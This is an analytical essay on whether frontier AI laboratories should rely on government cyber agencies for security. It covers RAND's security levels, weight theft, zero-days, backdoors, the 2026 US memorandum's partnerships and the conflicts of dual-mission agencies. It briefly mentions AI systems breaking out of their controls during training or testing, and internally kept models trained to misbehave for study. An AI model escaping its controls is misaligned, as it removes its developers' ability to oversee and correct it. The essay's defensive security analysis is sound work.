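# Should AI laboratories rely on government cyber agencies for their security?

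## What AI laboratories must protect, and which agencies offer to help

Frontier AI laboratories are companies that train AI models to match or exceed the most capable existing ones. Well-known examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to steal from these companies, and few companies know how to keep a determined intelligence service out. Government cyber agencies know a great deal about how to do this, but some learned it partly by breaking into other people's systems. Each agency also belongs to a government, often one with legal power over the laboratory the agency offers to help.

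### What an attacker would want

The most obvious target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation whose study of weight security gave the field much of its vocabulary, argued that weights attract thieves mostly because they are expensive to produce. Training takes enormous computing power, a huge body of data and many technical refinements, and the weights condense all of that into a few terabytes. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who copies the weights avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into, and enough computing power to run the model. The thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND put the cost of running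 the model at under half a cent for roughly 750 words.

The thief can also use the model without the laboratory's supervision. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry effort to protect AI systems from states, pointed out in a talk (Thiergart 2025, *Security*) that whoever holds stolen weights can remove the safety training. The loss is also permanent. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

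A stolen model may not stay valuable for long, because companies such as China's Z.ai publish the weights of strong models for anyone to download. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 of its narrow cyber tasks as the most cyber-capable models released four months earlier. In 2025 AISI had measured the lag of such open models at six to ten months. On these tasks, then, a thief might gain only a few months over simply waiting, though AISI cautions against using the result to predict future models. Thiergart accepts that rivals may catch up and argues that laboratories would then have to worry more about sabotage. If two countries are nearly level and both use AI to speed up their AI research, one could decide the race by quietly corrupting the other's training data or model.

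Attackers would also want algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, reports that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold gain each year, and a thief could get several years of gains at once. Insights are also much harder to protect than weights, which can be kept on a few guarded servers. An insight may be a few lines of code, a chat message or something a researcher remembers. The experts consulted for the study thought that even the weakest class of attacker could plausibly obtain insights through people, such as staff who talk too freely at a conference. Thiergart gives the example of an engineer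 who took more than 500 documents on chip design from Google.

Unreleased models can be more dangerous than any model on sale. A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, lists the kinds that laboratories keep for internal use: versions without safeguards, versions with extra skill at hacking, and models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. Outsiders rarely examine these models.

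Customer data is the most familiar asset. People and businesses send laboratories their questions, contracts and source code, and spies sought similar material from email and telephone companies long before AI models existed. Unlike the other assets, customer data is something the laboratory's own government may also want and may have a legal way to obtain.

### How much protection is enough

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can likely thwart an OC3 operation. Each security level includes every measure from the levels below it.

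| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers (OC1) | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Weights stored only on servers, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees (OC3) | Software interfaces that hinder copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent security layers |
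| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network for weights, eight independent layers |

Moving from SL3 to SL5 changes a laboratory's daily work. At SL3, authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive operations need more than one person's approval, and guards search the premises for unauthorised devices. At SL5, the weights, apart from those in production use, sit on a network with no connection to the outside world. Nobody enters unsupervised, and the laboratory buys hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers or makes its own. It must not connect an external device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent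 fault.

Protection has to go this far because of the size of the opponent. *Threat Model*, a web page on the adversaries of SL5 systems, describes operations comparable to 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, using skills years ahead of public knowledge and access built up over decades. Few commercial security teams plan for operations like these.

These levels are based on expert judgement, and nobody has tested them against a real state. RAND interviewed 32 people, six of them government specialists in information security. The interviewees largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A laboratory that adopts the SL5 list should not assume that it provides a known level of security.

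There is no reliable public record of which security level each laboratory has reached. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some well behind. In 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3, with isolated measures from SL4, such as Anthropic's rule that only approved programs may run. Both estimates come from outsiders. The commentary also lists lapses that attackers much weaker than a state could exploit, and that laboratories could prevent without a spy agency's help. In March 2026 a badly configured publishing system exposed information about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, before the company meant to announce it. In April an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach the model itself.

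The argument for government help is strongest at SL5, the highest security level. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would likely require help from the national security community. Thiergart likewise says that SL5 requires industry and government to work together, whereas SL4 and below do not. Her project, the SL5 Task Force, has since gathered more than 50 participants, including laboratory decision-makers and national security leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposed a first version of a standard. Such attempts by outsiders to specify what SL5 requires may eventually make laboratories less dependent on private advice from agencies.

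The RAND framework mostly assumes that state attackers are foreign, and its five levels were not meant to measure protection against a laboratory's own government. RAND warns that laboratories will find their weights significantly harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations at home.

### Flaws, secrets and backdoors

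Much of what agencies know concerns weaknesses in ordinary software, including zero-days. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. The most capable states hold many zero-days and may find them years before anyone else does. Defenders therefore have to assume that some of their protections will fail, which is why RAND wants so many independent layers of defense at the higher security levels.

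Somebody who finds such a flaw can practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately and publishing the details after a fix or a deadline. A government agency can instead keep the flaw secret and use it to get into other people's computers. The agency's choice between telling the maker and keeping the flaw is called an equities decision. A laboratory runs much the same operating systems and network equipment as everyone else, so these decisions affect its security even if it never talks to an agency.

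A backdoor is a deliberate, hidden weakness that lets anyone who knows its secret bypass a protection. RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including backdoors planted in the algorithms, protocols or products that control access. The risk applies to advice as well as equipment, because an expert could deliberately recommend a weak encryption method.

### Does the adviser also attack?

The most useful way to sort the agencies is by whether they also break into systems. A dual-mission agency breaks into systems to gather foreign intelligence and also advises on defending them. The table shows each agency's place in its government.

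| Body | Parent or responsible minister | Official role | Also attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA (US) | Defense Department; also part of the intelligence community | Foreign signals intelligence; protection of national security systems | Yes |
| GCHQ, including the NCSC (UK) | Foreign Secretary | Signals intelligence and advice on protecting information, under a 1994 statute | Yes |
| ASD (Australia) | Defence Minister | Foreign intelligence, offensive operations and cyber defence, under a 2001 statute | Yes |
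| CSE (Canada) | Minister of National Defence | Foreign intelligence, cyber defence and active cyber operations, under a 2019 statute | Yes |
| CISA (US) | Department of Homeland Security | Defence of civilian federal networks; help for critical infrastructure | No |
| NIST, including its AI testing centre (US) | Commerce Department | Measurement and technical standards; voluntary AI testing | No |
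| AI Security Institute (UK) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Research on and testing of advanced AI | No |
| ANSSI (France) | Prime Minister, through the defence and security secretariat | National cyber defence, certification and regulation | No |
| BSI (Germany) | Interior Ministry | Protection of federal networks, certification and public advice | No |

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the largest of the dual-mission agencies. In 2023 it set up an AI Security Center within the office through which it works with private industry, according to KVIA's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023). The center has since been renamed, as NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* explains. It offers knowledge of threats drawn from intelligence and, in the agency's words, "a hacker mindset to defense". Its formal mission covers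 national security systems and the companies that supply the military, which plainly includes laboratories with Pentagon contracts. It is less clear whether the mission covers other laboratories, although the NSA also speaks of defending the nation's AI in general.

The NSA's attacking side is growing too. According to Kommersant's *Американская разведслужба станет интеллектуальнее*, the Washington Post reported in September 2026 on a plan to revive Tailored Access Operations, the agency's elite hacking unit. The plan would also create five directorates, including separate ones for AI and for cybersecurity. All five would be under General Joshua Rudd, who also heads Cyber Command, the military's arm for offensive cyber operations. In 2016, by contrast, the agency merged its attackers with its defenders, but a single director is responsible for both under either arrangement.

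GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, presents its defensive work through the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which publishes guidance and helps companies after attacks. A British company that deals only with the NCSC is still dealing with part of GCHQ. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and Canada's Communications Security Establishment (CSE) likewise each contain a public-facing cyber security centre.

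France and Germany keep their cyber defence agencies separate from their foreign intelligence services, as some critics of dual-mission agencies want other countries to do. France's ANSSI does not spy; the foreign intelligence service and the armed forces carry out the country's cyberattacks. Germany's BSI, however, answers to the Interior Ministry, which also oversees the federal police and the domestic intelligence service, so a laboratory would want to know who can give the BSI orders.

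The distinction is less clear among the American civilian bodies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is widely credited with setting the country's encryption standards, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). Since 2024 it has also housed the government's AI testing centre. The centre began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that its main role was more or less unchanged. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This renaming, like that of the NSA's centre, follows a September 2026 executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. The order defines the new term as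 the same technologies that the law already calls AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards. Such models are among the most sensitive things a laboratory has. Experts from across government may take part in the testing, and the agreements allow for it to be done in classified settings. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists coordination with the intelligence community among the centre's duties, so a laboratory that prefers a civilian tester may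 still find intelligence officials involved.

The centre's independence within the government is also in doubt. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to a fuller text of that story in N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. A body this small would struggle to replace the NSA's knowledge of foreign attackers even if it were fully independent.

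The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a longer record of helping private companies, and its job is defence, but it too works with the NSA. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the three agencies jointly issued ten voluntary practices for AI developers whose systems break out of their controls during training or testing. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told intelligence agencies to expand their partnerships with the commercial sector, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026).

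There are broadly three positions on what a laboratory should do with such offers:

- Rely on the national agencies, because no company can match what they know about the most capable state attackers.
- Keep them at a distance, because an agency that also attacks may want some weaknesses to survive, and its government may turn cooperation into control.
- Accept only help that the laboratory or independent experts can check, such as the details of a specific flaw, and decline whatever has to be taken on trust.

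## The case for relying on national agencies

People who want laboratories to rely on national agencies rarely argue that spies are trustworthy. They argue that a laboratory cannot stop the most capable states without help that only a government can give. The argument runs as follows:

1. The most dangerous attackers are states.
2. Defending against them takes classified knowledge of their methods, thorough vetting of staff and inspection of hardware.
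3. Companies cannot lawfully obtain some of these things and cannot afford the rest.
4. So a laboratory cannot reach SL5 without the state.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this argument forcefully in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. He expects every intelligence service in the world to make AI its top priority once governments understand what is at stake. He thinks laboratories could stop ordinary industrial spies by themselves, and points to trading firms that keep secrets an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But he thinks laboratories would need a government's help to stop a determined state, because only a government has the authority to vet employees intensively and threaten leakers with prison, and only agencies like the NSA know enough about how states attack.

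RAND and the SL5 Task Force are more moderate. They expect the laboratory to stay in charge and the government to help with the hardest parts of security. Gladstone AI, a consultancy that has advised the US government on AI risks, put more weight on hardware in its 2025 report *America's Superintelligence Project*. Many data-centre components come from China, so a foreign service could tamper with them before a laboratory switches them on. Some laboratories want help too. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House for classified channels for laboratories and intelligence agencies to share information about threats, and for faster security clearances for people in the industry.

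### How much of this is evidence?

The first premise has the most evidence behind it, although little of that evidence concerns AI laboratories. Aschenbrenner lists things that states or weaker attackers have already done, such as altering Google's source code and stealing 22 million security clearance files from the US government. Some of his examples come from the American side. Most experts attribute Stuxnet, the best-known attack on an isolated nuclear programme, to the United States and Israel. It sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. The agencies offering help therefore know from experience how such attacks work.

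There is less public evidence about AI models. The leaks RAND counted involved Meta and the French company Mistral. In both cases the weights got out after the company had given outsiders access, and there is no sign that a spy was involved. According to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023), an NSA study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge before the agency set up its centre. That judgement is relevant, but the agency was about to take on the work when it made it.

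The second premise rests mostly on expert judgement. RAND looked for successful real attacks to decide which methods of theft to include. For a few advanced methods it found no public evidence and relied on several experts who said states had used them. It then asked experts how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker, showed them the tentative scores, held workshops and took a rough average. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods.

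This was a sensible way to study a secret subject, but outsiders cannot check the most important testimony. The people RAND thanked include Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, and Anne Neuberger, who once led its cybersecurity directorate. They were well placed to know what states can do, though people who spent years in an agency may also think more highly of its help. RAND also interviewed 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies, so the study reflected much more than the agencies' view.

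RAND also studied only the measures that laboratories could take themselves, not what governments should do. It concluded that SL5 would likely need the national security community, but it did not set out in detail which agency should do what. One could accept that conclusion and still think that most of the help should come from agencies that do not spy. For example, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out most American background investigations, and the NSA does not have to be involved.

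The third premise's claim about law is strong, but its claim about money is weaker. American law forbids a company to break into an attacker's servers to see what the attacker is planning, and only the government can grant a security clearance. A laboratory cannot remove either limit by spending more. Cost is less of an obstacle than it was. The largest operations that SL5 has to withstand might cost a state $1 billion, and the leading laboratories now spend far more than that on computing, though they may still be unwilling to pay for security. Aschenbrenner notes that a security measure that slows research by 10% hurts a laboratory if its rivals do not adopt it. This is a reason for the government to impose a common standard, which it could do without sending anyone from an intelligence agency into a laboratory.

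Aschenbrenner supports the last step with an estimate from an unnamed security expert. The expert thought that China could probably steal the weights of a very advanced model even after an all-out private effort, if this were its top priority, and that getting the probability below 10% would take something close to a government project. It is hard to know how much to trust one anonymous estimate, especially since it supports a much larger role for the state than RAND or the SL5 Task Force proposed.

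The argument makes a good case that SL5 needs some things only governments have. It does not establish that a laboratory should let an agency direct its security, and it has little bearing on SL3 or SL4, which Thiergart thinks industry can reach without the government.

### Could OpenAI tell who had broken in?

A company may not know who has attacked it, which is one practical reason to involve an agency. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Cade Metz of the New York Times reported the theft in July 2024, citing two people familiar with it.

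OpenAI's executives told their staff and board about the hack in April 2023, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. According to Metz, they did not consider it a threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

A company would have difficulty establishing alone that a government ordered a theft. Investigators usually identify an attacker by comparing the servers, malicious software and working habits in one break-in with those in others, but the victim has only its own records. A careful state service can hire a criminal or pose as one, and those records might then point to a private individual.

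A commercial security firm can identify attackers better than a single victim can, because it investigates attacks on many victims. In 2013 the American firm Mandiant publicly traced a long series of thefts to a unit of the Chinese military. An agency like the NSA has a further advantage, because it may be listening to the attackers' communications and so may learn who gave them their orders.

None of this shows that OpenAI was wrong. There is no public evidence that the hacker worked for a state, and the FBI or the NSA might not have known either. But OpenAI could have given the FBI the addresses and tools the hacker used without letting anyone into its network, and an agency could have checked whether they matched a known group. The breach is therefore a good reason to report attacks to the government, but a much weaker reason to rely on it more closely.

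Metz also reported that Aschenbrenner sent OpenAI's board a memo after the breach, arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government from stealing its secrets. OpenAI, which dismissed him in 2024, disputed his description of its security and said his concerns had not led to his departure.

### What the United States offered in 2026

In section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump gave four officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the country's most advanced AI. The officials were the Secretary of War, who heads the Defense Department; the Secretary of Energy; the Director of National Intelligence; and the director of the NSA, who was to act through the agency's AI centre.

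Under the memorandum, partnerships "may include" six kinds of help, so the agencies can leave any of them out. The help depends on available funds, and a company that does not receive it has no right to sue. The memorandum does not define the six kinds, so the table below describes what each would normally involve.

| Help offered | What the laboratory receives | What the agency must see | Could a private firm supply it? |
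|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Technical traces of known attackers; warnings of planned attacks | Very little, unless the laboratory reports back | Partly, but it cannot spy on foreign attackers |
| Joint AI red-team exercises | A list of weaknesses that friendly attackers found | Defences, networks and possibly models | Mostly, but without classified techniques |
| Personnel vetting | Checks of staff against government records | Names, roles and personal histories | Only ordinary background checks |
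| Joint security research | New protective technology | Technical requirements and some designs | Often, given enough time and money |
| Data-centre security | Inspections and advice on buildings, networks and equipment | Site plans, network layouts and lists of suppliers | Mostly, but without secret knowledge of compromised suppliers |
| Support like that given to defence contractors | Filtering, scanning and testing of networks | Internet lookups and exposed systems | Mostly, but without the NSA's own intelligence |

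Threat intelligence is the easiest kind of help to accept, because any laboratory can read a published advisory without telling the agencies anything. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA published one about Chinese AI companies that were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation, a threat the memorandum singles out, means training one model on the answers of another. It lets a rival copy some of the other model's abilities without stealing the weights.

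A private warning that a foreign service is preparing to attack a particular laboratory would be much more useful, but it could be awkward to act on. Only employees with clearances may receive classified information. If they learned that a supplier was compromised, they might be unable to tell their colleagues why the laboratory had to drop it. The laboratory would also have to take the warning on trust, because the agency would rarely reveal how it knew.

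In a red-team exercise, friendly attackers try to break through a defence so that its owner can repair it. "AI red-team" usually refers to testing how a model behaves when someone tries to misuse it, but the partnerships could also cover attempts to break into the laboratory. Aschenbrenner wants the NSA or a similar body to make such attempts continually. Commercial testers, some of whom used to work for intelligence agencies, already sell this service, but they cannot lawfully use the NSA's classified techniques. Those techniques are the reason to invite the agency in, but they also make the exercise risky, because a successful test would teach the agency's staff how to break into the laboratory.

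Testing a model may not require revealing so much data. NIST's AI testing centre has been working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

Private firms fall furthest short in vetting personnel. A background-check company can confirm a degree or find a criminal conviction, but it cannot search intelligence files to see whether a job applicant has been meeting a foreign spy. A full clearance investigation also covers finances, relatives and contacts abroad. Requiring clearances could do serious harm to AI laboratories, because many of their researchers are foreign nationals and the United States normally grants clearances only to citizens. A laboratory that allowed only cleared staff to work on its best models would lose some of the people who built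 them. It could reduce the harm by vetting only the few people with access to the model weights.

The memorandum specifies joint research projects "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". An example might be hardware that prevents large amounts of data from leaving a server even if an attacker controls the software. The government and the laboratory could develop this on test equipment, so the agency would never need to access a real model. The Energy Department has the facilities to help, since its national laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's largest computers. According to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, Congress has given the department $150 million through 2026 for work with industry. But that money is for creating AI models, and the memorandum does not set aside a sum for securing them.

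Companies can buy fences and guards for their data centres. They can also X-ray chips and other equipment and test them for tampering, but they own far too much to examine every part closely. An agency that knows which factory a foreign service has penetrated could tell them where to look, without ever entering the data centre.

### How the NSA helps defence contractors

The last kind of help on the list already exists for other companies. The NSA set up its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in 2020 to work with private firms. NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* describes four free services it offers to the defence industrial base (DIB), the companies that supply the military. A company qualifies if it has a Defense Department contract, even as a subcontractor, or access to the department's non-public information, so an AI laboratory with such a contract already qualifies.

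To enrol, the company emails the NSA, whose staff confirm that it qualifies. It then signs an agreement and chooses one or more of the services. A commercial provider helps with the setup, which sometimes takes less than half an hour. The Defense Department pays. The company does not have to report attacks to the NSA's center, although its contracts may require it to report them elsewhere.

The most widely described service is Protective DNS. When someone opens a website, the computer first looks up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). Protective DNS checks each lookup against lists of malicious sites and blocks any that match. The lists come from commercial firms and from the NSA, which draws partly on its foreign intelligence. If an employee clicks on a link in a fraudulent email, or malicious software tries to contact its owner, the block may stop the connection.

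In return, the agency receives data about the lookups, which its analysts use to study how states attack contractors (NSA, 2024). The data does not include the contents of messages or files, but it can reveal which cloud services a company uses and which organisations it has begun to deal with. A laboratory might consider some of that confidential.

The second service, attack surface management, lists a company's systems that are reachable from the internet, scans them for flaws, and gives priority to flaws that attackers are already using. The third is a secure channel through which NSA analysts share unpublished intelligence with the company's analysts and answer their questions.

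The fourth service tests internal networks by attacking them automatically. The software can attack from outside or simulate a malicious employee with or without a password, and it repeats the attack after a repair to confirm that the repair worked. The private firm Horizon3.ai, not the NSA, makes the software, which is called NodeZero, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA*.

The agency has published some results:

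- The number of enrolled organisations passed 600 in 2023, according to SecurityWeek, and by May 2024 the NSA counted more than 1,000 partners. The second figure includes large service providers, so the two may not be comparable.
- Protective DNS was handling 70 million lookups a day by May 2024 and had blocked billions of malicious ones.
- The automated tests found more than 50,000 flaws at about 200 contractors, who soon dealt with over 70% of them, as Defense One (2025) reported.

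These numbers show that contractors use the services and repair a good deal as a result, but the NSA has not published a comparison with similar companies that did not enrol, so we cannot tell from them how many thefts the services prevented. The tests found about 250 flaws per contractor, which suggests that many of these companies had fairly basic problems. That would not be surprising, since small businesses make up most of the defence supply chain. One satisfied customer in the NSA's account is a manufacturer with 8 to 32 workers.

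A frontier laboratory, by contrast, has its own security team and can buy NodeZero or a competing product directly. Its main reason to use the NSA's services would be the agency's unpublished intelligence. Even that would do little to protect weights at SL5, because their isolated network makes no internet lookups to filter. The services could help protect the ordinary office network, where researchers discuss their ideas and where the hacker who breached OpenAI stole information.

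It is uncertain whether a laboratory without a defence contract could get the same support. The NSA says two legal authorities, from 2019 and 2020, allow its center to exchange information with companies, and the second specifically concerns the defence industrial base. In the memorandum, the president asked for "similar" support for AI companies but told agencies to stay within existing law.

### The October 2026 deadline

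The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. There is no public record that any company had joined a partnership under section 4(c) by then.

Some partnerships between agencies and AI companies may exist in secret. In August, Tucker (2026) reported on undisclosed work between the administration and the industry in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures*. Late that month, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that many conversations were taking place, especially with frontier model companies, but he did not name any, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He was mainly discussing the agency's wish to use and test models rather than protect them.

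NIST's testing agreements from May do not count towards the deadline. They came before the memorandum, and the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees NIST, is not one of the four officials.

The government seems to have sidelined CISA. Geller (2026) reported on 5 October, in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, that the agency was absent from the government's latest AI security project. If that continues, laboratories that would prefer help from an agency that does not spy will have fewer options.

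In October 2026, a laboratory deciding what to do could read a list of possible help and look at what the NSA does for contractors, but it could not read the terms of a 4(c) partnership or see how one had worked for another laboratory.

### Agencies have lost their own secrets

An obvious objection to laboratories taking security advice from the government is that its agencies have often failed to protect themselves. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a huge number of classified documents from the NSA, and the agency later lost some of its hacking tools. The 22 million clearance records in Aschenbrenner's list were stolen from the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency, which discovered the theft in 2015.

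Aschenbrenner concedes that the record is imperfect but argues that nobody else has the necessary knowledge or powers. He also points out that private companies do badly against states. Russian hackers stole emails from Microsoft's executives, and Microsoft has far more security staff than most AI laboratories. His reply is reasonable, because a large agency that foreign services have targeted for decades will lose some secrets even if its security is good. An agency that manages its own staff poorly may also know a lot about attacking other people's networks, and a laboratory could still benefit from that knowledge.

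The reply is weaker for help that requires the laboratory to give an agency information, because a spy could then get that information from the agency without attacking the laboratory. Vetting AI researchers would add details of their finances, family ties and contacts abroad to the same kind of government files that hackers took from the personnel office. A foreign service could use those files to choose whom to bribe or blackmail. A thief could learn from a red-team report which defences had failed, and a saboteur could use the plans of a data centre.

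A laboratory can limit this risk without refusing all help. It can have the agency's testers write their report on the laboratory's computers and keep no copy, and it can submit only a few employees for government vetting. Threat intelligence carries much less risk because most of the information goes from the agency to the laboratory. If a spy steals that intelligence from the agency, the attackers may learn that someone has noticed their methods, but they learn very little about how the laboratory protects its models.

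## The case for distance, and the case for help that can be checked

A spy could steal a laboratory's secrets from an agency even if everyone at the agency meant well. Critics of dual-mission agencies also worry that such an agency may want something the laboratory does not.

In August 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, President Obama asked five people, the President's Review Group, to examine American surveillance. The group wrote that December that NSA staff who have found a way into a device may be reluctant to see the flaw fixed, because the fix would shut them out too. Yet the NSA also had a defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, which was supposed to protect systems from such flaws.

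This conflict matters even if the NSA wants American laboratories to be safe from China, as it presumably does. A laboratory may use the same routers and operating systems as a foreign ministry that the NSA is spying on. If the agency warned the laboratory about a flaw in one of those routers, the laboratory might tell the manufacturer, and the NSA would lose its access to the ministry. The agency would therefore be tempted to leave the flaw out of its advice, so the advice could be accurate and still leave the laboratory exposed.

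The laboratory could not easily notice the omission, because the agency keeps most of what it knows secret. The case for distance therefore combines a conflict of interest with unequal information:

1. A dual-mission agency benefits from some weaknesses in widely used products.
2. This gives it a reason to slant its advice or leave things out.
3. A laboratory knows too little to tell slanted advice from honest advice.
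4. So a laboratory should not rely on the agency's advice.

The case for distance depends both on agencies having different interests from laboratories and on laboratories being unable to check what agencies tell them. Either problem alone can be manageable. Laboratories already deal with security firms that profit from exaggerating threats, and they manage by checking what the firms tell them. Patients know much less than their doctors, but this is usually tolerable because the doctor wants them to recover.

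Some critics think the NSA's internal politics make the conflict worse. In 2016 the defensive arm had about 3,000 people and the spying arm about eight times as many, according to a news report quoted by the national security blog emptywheel in *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* (2016). Senior managers can see the intelligence that a successful break-in produces, but when defence succeeds, usually nothing happens. Common Dreams' *President Obama's NSA Review Group Is Typical Administration Whitewash* (2013) pointed out that one person headed both the NSA and Cyber Command, as General Rudd does today. Both organisations gain from holes in encryption, so no powerful official had a strong reason to argue for closing them.

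Civil-liberties groups also worry about what the agencies will do with AI. The June 2026 memorandum that offered laboratories help replaced a Biden-era memorandum, whose accompanying framework prohibited some uses of AI and required safeguards for others. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum contains no such framework. EPIC was not discussing laboratory security, and its complaint matters to a laboratory mainly because the same agencies want to use the laboratory's models.

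### Is the case for distance right about the facts?

The argument depends on several factual claims, including that agencies keep important flaws secret and that they have sometimes given bad advice on purpose. The records on software flaws and encryption, which later sections examine, are the best evidence on both.

Laboratories can recognise some slanted advice, but not all of it. An engineer can test a report that a particular server is vulnerable, but not an agency's assurance that it has mentioned every problem it knows about.

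There is less evidence that foreign customers would leave. In 2014 the German government announced that it would end a contract with the American telephone company Verizon, partly because of Snowden's disclosures. But the government was worried about what American intelligence might access through the company, and Verizon could not have removed that worry just by refusing the NSA's security advice. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND, notes that Google and Microsoft already take part in classified intelligence-sharing. Both companies still sell a great deal abroad. Customers might accept a laboratory that receives warnings from the NSA but object to one that lets the agency monitor the servers holding their data.

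Distance also solves only part of the problem that motivates it. It protects the laboratory from bad advice, tampered equipment and agency staff who learn too much about its network. It doesn't protect the laboratory from security flaws the agency keeps secret, and the laboratory may miss a warning the agency would have willingly given.

The arguments for keeping government agencies at a distance are fairly strong reasons not to let an agency design a laboratory's defences or install equipment in them, but weak reasons not to read its warnings.

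### Help that a laboratory can check

The middle position is that a laboratory should accept government help to the extent that it can verify it. The table ranks the main kinds of help from easiest to hardest to verify.

| Help | What the laboratory can check | What it gives | A sensible condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published guidance | Nearly all of it, with help from outside experts | Nothing | Compare it with other countries' guidance; have cryptographers review advice on encryption |
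| Threat indicators and details of specific flaws | Whether an address appears in its logs; whether it can reproduce the flaw | Little, unless it reports back | Test before making large changes |
| Private warnings based on secret sources | Sometimes a part, by searching for traces | Some staff may need clearances | Act when the precaution is cheap or useful anyway |
| Red-team exercises | Each weakness the testers report, but not whether they reported them all | Detailed knowledge of its defences | Record everything; keep real weights out of the test |
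| Personnel vetting | Very little, because the files are secret | Employees' personal histories | Vet only people with access to the weights |
| Sensors inside the network | What data leaves, if the laboratory controls the connection | A continuous view of its traffic | Keep them away from weights and customer data |
| Classified hardware or software | Only how it behaves from the outside | Reliance on a product it cannot inspect | Use it only on top of the laboratory's own protection |

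The grading is based on the principle that it is much easier to confirm that a weakness exists than to confirm that none remains. An agency with a conflict of interest can do far more damage by recommending a flawed product as safe than by pointing out real flaws.

Threat indicators are an example of help that is easy to check. If the NSA says that Chinese hackers use a certain internet address, the laboratory can search its records for that address. If the agency is wrong, the laboratory has wasted an afternoon. Agencies can often share such details from secret reports by writing a "tearline", a short version that leaves out how they learned the information. Mitch and colleagues describe a system in which a lead agency sends tearlines to laboratories, which search their networks and report what they find, even if they find nothing. The agency then removes the laboratories' names and passes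 on the results. The reports would improve future warnings, but each one also reveals a little about a laboratory's network to the agency.

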